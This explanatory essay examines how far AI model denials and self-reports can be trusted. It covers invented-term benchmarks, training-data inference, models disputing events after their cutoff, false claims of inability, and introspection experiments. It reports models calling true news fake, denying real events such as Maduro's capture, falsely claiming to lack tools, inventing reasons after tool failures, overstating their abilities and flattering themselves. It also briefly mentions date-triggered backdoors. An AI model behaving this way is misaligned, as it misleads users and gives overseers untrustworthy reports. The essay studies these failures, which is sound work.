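A model's denial would be better evidence if models were good at telling invented things from real ones. Jung and Gonen (2026) tested this in *PHANTOMBENCH* with more than 60,000 terms and names they invented by recombining parts of real ones. These included "entermolecule chemistry", a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human" and a historical event called "Battle for Wagner". They asked models whether these things exist, what they mean, and when and where they originated, and counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

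Results depended heavily on the question. The table shows how often four of the 21 models failed to abstain on invented terms, in percent.

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where was it discovered?" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, brief reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8 | 35.0 | 15.8 |

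GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost always recognised an invented term when asked whether it existed, but usually treated the term as real when the question assumed it was. Asking directly about existence was generally but not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain 29.3 percent of the time on invented names of events, places and works, even when asked whether they existed.

Bigger models were not reliably better. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights explained about half of the invented terms, compared with a quarter for the 8-billion version. These models are one or more generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about the latest ones. Jung and Gonen also found that commercial chatbots with web search often did better, probably because their searches found nothing.

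The models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on common, real ones, so a low rate of false acceptance may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts and on rare real ones, which appear at most 15 times in a very large collection of text. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, the abstention rates for invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.755. The correlation between invented and common concepts was 0.322. When models abstained, they also did so in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a spelling mistake.

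A correlation doesn't show that the rates are equal. A model could abstain on 80 percent of invented concepts and 50 percent of rare ones and still show this pattern. But the closer the two rates are, the less an abstention helps distinguish an obscure real thing from an imaginary one.

Even a correct abstention can contain false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 17 percent included a false or invented claim about something related. For example, a model may correctly say that it knows of no such syndrome, then wrongly suggest another one that the user may have meant.

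### How PhantomBench knows that something doesn't exist

To score these answers, Jung and Gonen had to be sure that their concepts were imaginary, which is itself a claim that something does not exist. Their evidence is that each concept had zero exact matches in Dolma, a published collection of text with more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

The PhantomBench paper acknowledges that a real concept may be missing from Dolma, which goes up to 2023. It can also be unclear whether a term counts as nonexistent. The paper's list of invented terms includes "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a sensible reading of the phrase, but PhantomBench would count that explanation as a hallucination. Some of the errors on questions about meaning may be of this kind, which would make the models look worse than they are. A question about where "Battle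 for Wagner" took place leaves less room for a harmless answer.

### Looking things up in the training data

For a few models, anyone can check what was in the training data, because the developers have published it. These models include OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, an older family built for research. A free index called infini-gram counts how often an exact sequence of words occurs in their pretraining data.

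Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used these counts for sentences from six classic novels and explains why each count is a minimum. The index counts only exact matches, so it misses a copy with curly quotation marks or a different line break. The six novels were certainly in both collections many times over, yet a 140-word paragraph from one of them typically returned zero. Checking a short, distinctive phrase is safer than pasting in a page.

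A search may also return zero matches only because the index was offline or the query was badly formed. Nik Khah guarded against this by starting each batch with a search for the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which are certainly in the index, and discarding the batch if that search found no matches.

### Reading the training data off the model

Where the training data are secret, researchers can instead use *membership inference*, which means trying to tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a text. The simplest version uses *loss*, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model, averaged over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss on a sentence suggests that the model was trained on it, although the loss can also be low because the sentence is a cliché.

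Nik Khah measured how well this works when the exact number of copies is known. Using a small OLMo 2 model's loss to distinguish between sentences from the middle of the novels and unseen sentences gave an AUC of only 0.60, not much better than chance. Most of the unseen sentences were copies with one word changed. More copies didn't raise the AUC in this range. It was 0.66 for sentences with one to nine copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999.

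The result rose to 0.83 for twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, though the margin of error is wide with so few lines. Because these lines are famous everywhere, it is also hard to separate the effect of this model's training from whatever else makes them predictable.

Nik Khah then ran the same sentences through an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model, whose training data contain different numbers of copies of them. If exposure has a lasting effect, a sentence should have a relatively lower loss in the model trained on more copies of it. The results showed this pattern, but only weakly. Within each book, the rank correlation was about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation, and exposure accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. The study covers literary English and models of up to 13 billion weights, and larger models may retain more.

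### Inserting documents on purpose

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, covering 50 billion tokens, but replaced a tiny part of the official data with their own documents. The documents came in 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went in. The researchers could then compare their model with the official one, which had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

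When the model saw a new document once, the inserted document gained more in probability than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. But the gain was tiny, about 2 percent per token, and varied a great deal between documents.

The AUC was 0.767 with the official model as a baseline, which outsiders would not normally have. When Banaei and colleagues set a single threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. Methods without a baseline model stayed close to chance.

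Such a test can hardly ever support the claim that a document was not in the training data. It misses 96.2 percent of the documents that were in the data and gives a correct negative for 99 percent of those that weren't. If the chance that the model saw a document was 50 percent before the test, a negative result lowers it to about 49 percent.

The test worked better in some cases. With a separate threshold for each type of source, it caught about half of the short posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. It also did better with repetition, catching 79 percent of papers that the model had seen eight times, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. When evidence was combined across a collection, thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the inserted documents had been part of the training.

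Banaei and colleagues also found that a document's probability jumped soon after the model processed it and then declined as training continued. By the end, documents from the first part of the run kept at most 21 percent of their measured peak. This is direct evidence that being in the training data doesn't guarantee a lasting trace in the weights. But a document can become slightly more probable without the model being able to answer any questions about it, so these results don't measure recall.

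A model can also get better at predicting a document it was never trained on. Training on other scientific papers raised the probability of papers left out of training by more than including a paper raised its own probability. If a model predicts a paper unusually well, it may have trained on similar papers instead.

### Text that was never there

A language model can complete a passage word for word even if that passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce exactly from the first. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 percent of them.

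Most of the explanations are ordinary ones: the data still contained near-copies or shorter pieces of the passages, and some passages followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1 percent. However, they could deliberately build training sets that led a model to complete a passage even though, by the usual definitions, the sets didn't contain it.

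The results show that "it was in the training data" needs a definition before anyone can call it true or false. Suppose the training data lacked the Hungarian paper but included a review article that summarised the trial in one sentence. The model could have learned of the trial from that sentence, but for a question about copyright, the paper's own wording matters.

Researchers can also look for signs that a model was trained on a text without access to the model's probabilities. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of a text, collected many continuations and measured how many word sequences these shared with the real continuation. This works on closed models such as GPT-4. Several of their test sets compare older texts with newer ones, so the method may partly detect a text's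 age, a weakness they acknowledge. The method also revealed less about newer models, such as GPT-4o, so their failure to reproduce a text is even weaker evidence that it was missing from their training data.

### A model's own word on its training data

A model may claim that "this paper was not in my training data", but it has no list of its training documents to check, and models have misstated even when their data end. It may have something like the recognition features in Gemma 2, which would give some basis for "I don't recognise that name". But those features track what the model can recall, and a model can fail to recall facts it has encoded. Failing to recognise a name is even less reliable as evidence about the training data, because a single exposure left little detectable trace even with exact probabilities and a nearly identical model for comparison.

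Like a denial about the world, a model's claim that it knows of no such thing is more informative if the thing would have appeared often in the training data. If a model recalls nothing about a novel that exists in thousands of copies online, serious possibilities include an unusual gap in the training data, a misspelled title, and training that discourages the model from discussing the book. The same claim about a small trial in a regional journal is very little evidence of anything.

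A model's claim to have seen something is easier to check than its claim not to have seen it. A model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage without searching has probably trained on that passage or a close copy. If it only describes a book and claims to have trained on it, the description could have come from reviews. If the developer has published the training data, a careful search of them is better evidence than anything the model outputs about them. If the data are secret, "it wasn't in my training data" is best read to mean that the model recalled nothing about it this time.

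## Why do models deny events after their training ended?

A model that answers without searching has no information about events after its training data ended, so "I don't know" would usually be the right reply to a question about one. But models often answer that the event never happened, that the user has the date wrong, or that the user's evidence is fake.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy couldn't convince the model that the year was 2025. According to a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, its pretraining data apparently ran only through 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. It replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes, and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. He then noticed he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he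 turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologised.

This is one user's account, but it shows that a model can argue that evidence is forged rather than accept true headlines. The model had some reason to be cautious, because users can fake anything they paste in and it couldn't check. But it should have needed very little evidence to accept a later date, since people can only use a finished model after its training data end.

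Search can correct a model's answer even when its reasoning still treats the search results as fake. In February 2026, a user published excerpts from the reasoning summaries that Gemini 3 Pro displays. When he asked who leads the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated search results from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality. For another question, the reasoning called the results simulated and treated the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. He found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case in which the model was only editing a newsletter about recent events in AI, but its reasoning treated the nonfiction text as a "purely fictional scenario".

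### "That didn't happen"

On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the search service Perplexity why the United States had done it. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired as saying that it used the free versions of the first three because most people use those. Claude and Gemini handled the question, but ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, quotes more of the reply, which attributed the user's "confusion" to causes such as sensational headlines and social media misinformation.

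Wired called such errors expected behaviour, because the training data of that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) instead attributes the error to the system's failure to search the first time. Perplexity's spokesperson gave Wired a related explanation, saying its software had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

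ChatGPT's failure to search explains why its information was out of date, but not why it denied the raid. Its training data ended in September 2024, so it contained no evidence either way about a raid in January 2026. Perplexity made the same mistake when it said that there had been no such invasion and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". CJR calls this answer technically accurate because it includes a date, but that seems generous because the date applies only to the claim that Maduro was still president.

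Models can keep disputing an event even after later news coverage of it. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, April 2026) reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT disputed Maduro's capture.

### Placing the cutoff too early

These denials probably come from several mistakes that build on each other. First, a model may place its training cutoff before the last months its data cover. People keep writing about an event for years, so when a developer collects the data, much of the text about those months hasn't been written yet, and the model learns less about them.

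In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date that best matches the knowledge a model shows of a particular source. They found that this date often differs drastically from the cutoff the developer reports, and that it varies between sources. One reason is that new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text.

Claude 3 Opus isn't the only model that gives too early a date for its own cutoff. These are some of the other results from *LLMLagBench*, with the dates when each model's knowledge of the news dropped:

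| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

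Of the 23 models whose developers state a training cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date for it, six gave the same month and none gave a later one.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores fit the thin-coverage explanation. On news questions scored out of 2, it averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. But thin coverage can't explain why gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its knowledge dropped. OpenAI gives the same cutoff for the much older GPT-3.5, so the model may have been repeating what the web says about its predecessor. A model can also copy a date from its system prompt. One reply in *Stealth Model Swap?*, a forum thread about GPT-5.5 giving its cutoff as June 2024, suggests this as the likely reason.

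Developers' own dates can also be inconsistent or incomplete. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, but the company's *Models overview* gives that date only as the model's reliable cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, so a model may have some information from the following months. The release date is a safer upper limit on what a model knows, unless someone has since added newer information to the system prompt.

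### Taking the cutoff for the present

The second mistake is to treat the end of the training data as today. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used verb tenses to test for this. They gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". They repeated this for other years and defined the model's current year as the first in which the present and future forms were more probable than the past forms.

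In 13 models that had only been pretrained, that year differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. It was early in eight models, exact in four and late in one.

The researchers also asked models directly what year it was. After pretraining alone, the OLMo 2 models gave answers averaging between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model and the stage of training. After training on example conversations, they consistently answered 2023, the year their data ended. So training a model to be a useful assistant can also teach it to give an old year as the current one.

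When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a different year in the prompt, the model's direct answer changed in 94.6 percent of 351 attempts with different target years, but the year implied by its verb tense changed in only 1.7 percent. A model can therefore name the right year while its other word choices still fit an earlier one. Most of the models they tested were small and several years old, so the latest ones may behave differently.

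### Explaining the evidence away

A model that assumes the wrong year treats evidence of later events as suspicious. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user correctly told the model that it was 3 April 2025. The model's written reasoning cited an "internal clock", which language models don't have. It listed the possibilities that the user had made a typing error, was mistaken, was testing the model, or had the wrong time on his computer, but not that the model's own date was outdated.

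If it had been 2024, a typing error would have been a sensible guess. The mistake was the assumed year, and better reasoning from that assumption wouldn't have helped. Another person in the thread showed Gemini a security camera picture and eventually persuaded it that he was sending information from the future, so it accepted his evidence but still kept the wrong year.

Such mistakes can waste people's time by sending them to look for faults that don't exist. One user warned that the model kept attributing a technical problem to a wrong date setting. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a coding tool that offered to add links about a war while a user was converting his website to another format. The links were invented, and the model's explanation was that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave him current links.

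A model may even deny events from before its cutoff. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. Willison (2026) says in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the model would otherwise have denied this, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic gives August 2025 as the end of this model's training data, seven months after the inauguration. If Willison is right, the older text influenced the model more than the newer text did. Anthropic may also have carried the line over from an earlier model's prompt. It removed the line for Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

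### Do models know where their knowledge ends?

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what models know about each period with what they claim to know. Its test, FinDendro, has 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model chose a value. In another, it also had to choose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value" followed by its best guess. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27 percent.

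GPT-5 was right about 76 percent of the facts but claimed to know only 38 percent. It was right about 61 percent of the facts it said it didn't know. That figure was 75 percent for the period before its accuracy dropped and 33 percent for the period afterwards, so "I don't know" meant very different things before and after the cutoff. These answers weren't necessarily dishonest, because a person who is three-quarters sure might also choose "I do not know" when the only alternative is "I know".

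GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on monthly financial figures was no better than chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023. *LLMLagBench* found that the same model's knowledge of the news declined in two steps, in February and September 2023, so its effective cutoff was about two years earlier for the financial figures than for the news.

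Qian and colleagues also told the models to assume it was the end of the month before each event. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76 to 75 percent. This is a problem for anyone testing whether a model can predict past events without using what it already knows. The result is mildly encouraging for denials, because the prompt can change what a model claims to know without adding to what it knows.

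### How much does silence about last month prove?

A model can reason better about later events by estimating how long ago its training data ended. If people use a model evenly from 6 to 24 months after its cutoff, the average conversation takes place 15 months after the cutoff. Without other clues to the date, the model should add 15 months to its cutoff to estimate the current date. If it also tends to place its cutoff 6 months too early, it should add 21 months to the cutoff it estimates.

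The time between a model's training cutoff and its use varies. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on data up to January 2026 and released it that April. ChatGPT's training data ended about 15 months before Wired asked it about Maduro.

Now suppose a user mentions an event that is as likely as not to have happened. The model recalls 90 percent of such events if they happened before its cutoff, and never recalls one that didn't happen. The odds rule then gives the chance that the event happened, given that the model recalls nothing about it:

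| When the event would have happened | Chance that this was before the cutoff | Chance that it happened, if the model recalls nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Last month | 0% | 50% |
| 12 months ago | 33% | 41% |
| 18 months ago | 67% | 29% |
| 24 months ago | 100% | 9% |

A model's failure to recall an event from last month is no evidence about whether it happened, because the model would recall nothing either way. Even for an event a year ago, failure to recall it is weak evidence. But a model that mistakes its training cutoff for the present treats last month as covered by its training data, so it would put the chance that the event happened at 9 percent instead of 50. That could be enough to make the model deny the event when it only lacks information about it.

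If the prompt contains the date, the model doesn't need an average. It can compare the date of the supposed event with its training cutoff, allowing for thin coverage of the last few months before the cutoff.

### What developers tell models to do

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and apps give the model the current date at the start of every conversation. These system prompts don't apply to products that other companies build through Claude's programming interface, so those companies may have to supply the date themselves.

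The 9 November edition of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from today, which keeps the date of the model's information separate from the date of the conversation. For current officeholders, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and point to web search. The prompt also tells the model not to confirm or deny later events it can't check, as do the instructions for Claude Fable 5.1.

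Anthropic supplies the facts about one event after the model's training ended. In June 2026 it suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The prompt describes this and tells Claude to confirm it if asked, adding that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". With only the general rule, the model would have had to reply that it couldn't know whether this happened. No developer can write such a notice for every event, so the model has to search for most news.

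In marketing quoted by CJR, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will decide whether to search based on the question. The companies don't disclose how these decisions work. If the decision depends on a model that treats its training cutoff as the present, it could mistake a question about a surprising event for one with a false premise, and the system might not search when a search is most needed.

### The cost of believing every claim

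If a model accepted every reported event, anyone could tell it that a bank had collapsed and get an answer that treated the story as fact. Models already tend to explain invented terms when a question treats them as real. Accepting any date is also risky, because attackers could use a false year to trigger harmful behaviour hidden in a model, as van Adrichem and colleagues note.

Maduro's capture shows why evidence about an event should be checked separately from the event itself. Dirga (2026) reports in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos* that many viral images of the arrest were AI-generated, although the arrest was real. A model could correctly reject one of those pictures as fake and still be wrong to conclude that he had not been arrested.

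A model should therefore need very little evidence to accept that time has passed since its cutoff, but more to accept that a particular event has happened. "I can't confirm or deny that" is safer than a denial, but on its own it doesn't help the user much. Without search, ChatGPT could have answered that Maduro was president when its information ended in September 2024, that it couldn't know what had happened since, and that the user should check the news.

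## Is "I cannot" a reliable report about the model itself?

When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, it apparently could have searched the web but didn't. Models also sometimes claim they can't search, open a file or tell the time when they can. Such claims are *self-reports*, statements a model makes about its own knowledge, training, abilities or inner state. People may trust them more than claims about the world, because they expect a speaker to know what it can do.

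### Four reasons for the same sentence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to read a spreadsheet and it replies, "I can't open files." The reply may be true because the software gives the model no way to open them. The model may be repeating a stock phrase that was true of most chatbots its training data described. It may have a tool for opening files but answer without checking the list of tools in its context window. Or its developer may have trained or instructed it to refuse, even though it can open files.

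The wording rarely shows which of these is true. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 classification of refusals, groups "I cannot fulfill this request" with "I refuse" and "I won't write that". It treats "It looks like I can't" as a softer way to refuse, so the apparent doubt may only be politeness.

In January 2026, a user published six exchanges with Claude Opus 4.5 on an online forum. The model could run commands on a Linux computer, as its system prompt stated, and one short command shows the time. But when he asked for the time, it replied that it had no clock. It usually ran the command after he objected. After the first two exchanges, he added a standing instruction to check the available tools before saying it couldn't do something, but the denials continued. In one exchange, the model tried a web search, which didn't help, and then told him to look at his own device. In another, it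 denied having a clock while helping him write about this problem.

His explanation is that the model picks a familiar phrase before it takes the rest of its context into account. This is speculation, and it partly repeats the model's own account of its mistake, which is another self-report. The six incidents, all with one user, show that a model can deny having a tool even when its instructions mention the tool and tell it to check, but they can't show how often this happens.

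### Answers lost when a tool appears

A model that has been given a tool may also deny an ability that it shows without one. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 easy questions on ten subjects, with and without a tool that was related to the subject but didn't help answer the question. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, an instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when it had a tool for looking up the current weather.

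Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. The last column shows the results with an added instruction that tools are optional and don't limit the model's general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with the unneeded tool | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
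| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

Flash-Lite rarely called the tool, so most of its failures can't have come from using the tool wrongly. Llama called it in three quarters of cases, so misuse probably explains more of its errors. Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. The instruction worked without giving the models any new facts about the subjects, which supports this explanation.

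The instruction can also discourage models from using a tool they need. With the instruction, GPT-OSS 20B called the tool for 72.4 percent of the questions that required it, down from 94.4 percent. However, Llama's share of correct answers to such questions rose from 35 to 87.2 percent, so the instruction doesn't always involve a trade-off.

The scoring recorded only whether a reply contained the right answer, so we don't know how many of the lost answers were explicit claims of inability. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect varied so much between them that we can't safely assume a newer model would show it.

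### When "I can" is wrong

Models make the opposite mistake too. For *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 tasks that agents should have been unable to complete. They had three strong models carry out ordinary tasks, then removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. Two people checked a sample of 283 tasks and judged 94.7 percent of them impossible with the remaining tools.

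Each agent had instructions to judge first whether it could do the task and to stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 still went ahead with 23.5 percent of the impossible tasks, averaged over four collections, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9 percent. The rate was lower when one model planned the task and another carried it out. The best pair went ahead with 2.6 percent, perhaps because a plan has to name the tools it needs.

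A missing tool doesn't always make "I can't" true. Cheng and colleagues report that agents sometimes got the right answer anyway, and in 91 of 100 cases they checked, the agent had answered without calling any required tools. The agents may have memorised the answers from a public test. It is unclear how common this was, because the paper's counts of completed tasks match the number of tasks the agents merely went ahead with.

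A model can also be right that it can't supply something but wrong about why. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examined agents whose tools had failed. In 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt, the agent either gave a value the tool had not returned or invented a reason for withholding one. This depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply was marked as a failure; when it was, the agents reported the failure honestly. An agent that says "that record is confidential" may therefore have invented the explanation, even if it didn't get the record.

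### Predicting success

A model can usually tell whether it has a tool by reading a list, but it has to predict whether it can solve a hard problem. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try the tasks separately. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

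In a second experiment, models were offered nine such tasks in sequence. A model could decline a task or attempt it, earning a dollar for success and losing a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more often after failures and earned more as a result, but every model remained overconfident. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, so the main problem was that the estimates were too high.

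More experience with a task didn't reliably help either. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after each step of a longer programming task, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found an even larger gap between predicted and actual success after agents had finished their work. A Gemini model predicted success in 77 percent of cases but had succeeded in 22 percent.

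These results might suggest giving more weight to "this is too hard for me" than to "I can do this", because models usually overestimate what they can do. But none of these experiments tested such remarks in ordinary conversation, and a model's view of its own limits can be unstable. *Mirage of Mastery* (2025) found that every model tested changed its judgement of whether it could do a task in over 45 percent of cases when the task changed slightly.

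Models can also overlook their real limits. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a question they would probably get wrong. None wrote one as simple as "At what time was this question generated?"

### A description of AI assistants in general

One explanation for both kinds of error is that a model describing itself mostly describes AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) with nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. They measured how often each model did certain things in different situations, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected. Then they asked the model to predict those rates and compared its predictions with answers about "capable AI agents in general".

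The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation.

| Prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| From a description of the situation, about itself | 0.04 |
| From a description, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| From the exact test questions, about itself | 0.24 |
| From the exact test questions, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
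| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |

Models' predictions were more accurate when they saw the test questions, but no more accurate when they were asked about themselves instead of AI agents in general. Their answers about themselves were also more flattering. When they had only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for other agents. A model's claim that it would never do something is therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

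The study is weaker evidence about abilities. Only one of its nine tests measured what models could do, and nearly all the variation on that test was common to all the models, so there was little for a model to know about itself specifically. But Blandfort and Pawar's proposed explanation, that models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text, would also fit the missing-clock example. Most chatbots people had written about couldn't tell the time, and a model that describes itself as a typical chatbot will be wrong about any tool it has that the typical chatbot lacked.

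### What would make a report introspective?

*Introspection* means finding out about one's own inner states by some route that outsiders don't have. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its internal state introspective:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
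- That influence runs inside the model, not through text the model has already written and could read back.
- The model first represents the fact that it is in that state, instead of just turning the state into words.

According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Song and colleagues (2025) also require the report to be more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same amount of computation or less.

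Claude's "I have no clock" fails the first condition because it was false. If the model would have produced the same sentence with or without the command tool, the claim fails the second too. Even a true and well-founded claim about tools wouldn't need introspection, since anyone who can read the tool list can check it. Perfect introspection also wouldn't reveal whether the software outside the model will run a command. "I don't recognise that name" is a better candidate for an introspective report, because it concerns what the weights contain and researchers have found features inside models that respond to unknown names.

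### Planting a thought

Introspection is hard to test because nobody knows for certain what state a model is in. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, got round this by creating the state. He recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a prompt in capital letters and for an ordinary prompt, and used the difference between them to represent "all caps". He then added that difference to the model's activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

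Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it detected an injected thought and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time when the injection was made at the right strength and the right point in the model. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey stresses that the models still fail most of the time and may have invented other details of their replies.

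In another experiment, he put the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's reply, and in the next turn the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's denial therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on the visible text.

Singh and colleagues doubt that such results show a model monitoring itself, because the model might only be detecting that something is unusual. To separate the two explanations, they used a prompt to push four open models towards a concept without editing their activations. The models often reported an injection anyway, even after instructions to distinguish a prompt's influence from an injection. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got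 too high. The message could be accurate even if the system printing it didn't represent its own state in the sense they require.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that a prompt changes a model's activations, as an injection does, so a model that confuses the two may have access to its state but be wrong about the cause. In that study, the researchers removed the injection before asking about it, and the transcript was the same with or without it. Injected concepts still had an average effect of 21.1 percentage points on the study's measure, compared with 0.24 for random noise of the same size. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found evidence that models process information about an internal state before they answer. The evidence for some access to internal states has grown, but researchers still dispute what kind of process provides that access.

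The success rate matters more for ordinary denials than this dispute does. If a model detects a planted thought one time in five under favourable conditions, there is little reason to trust its unprompted statements about what it can't do.

### Does a model know its own answers best?

Binder and colleagues (2024) compared models with outsiders more directly. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and each model predicted its own answers better than another model given the same information. Singh and colleagues note that this took special training and that the model might simply run through the answer internally. Binder and colleagues also found that the advantage was often limited to simple tasks.

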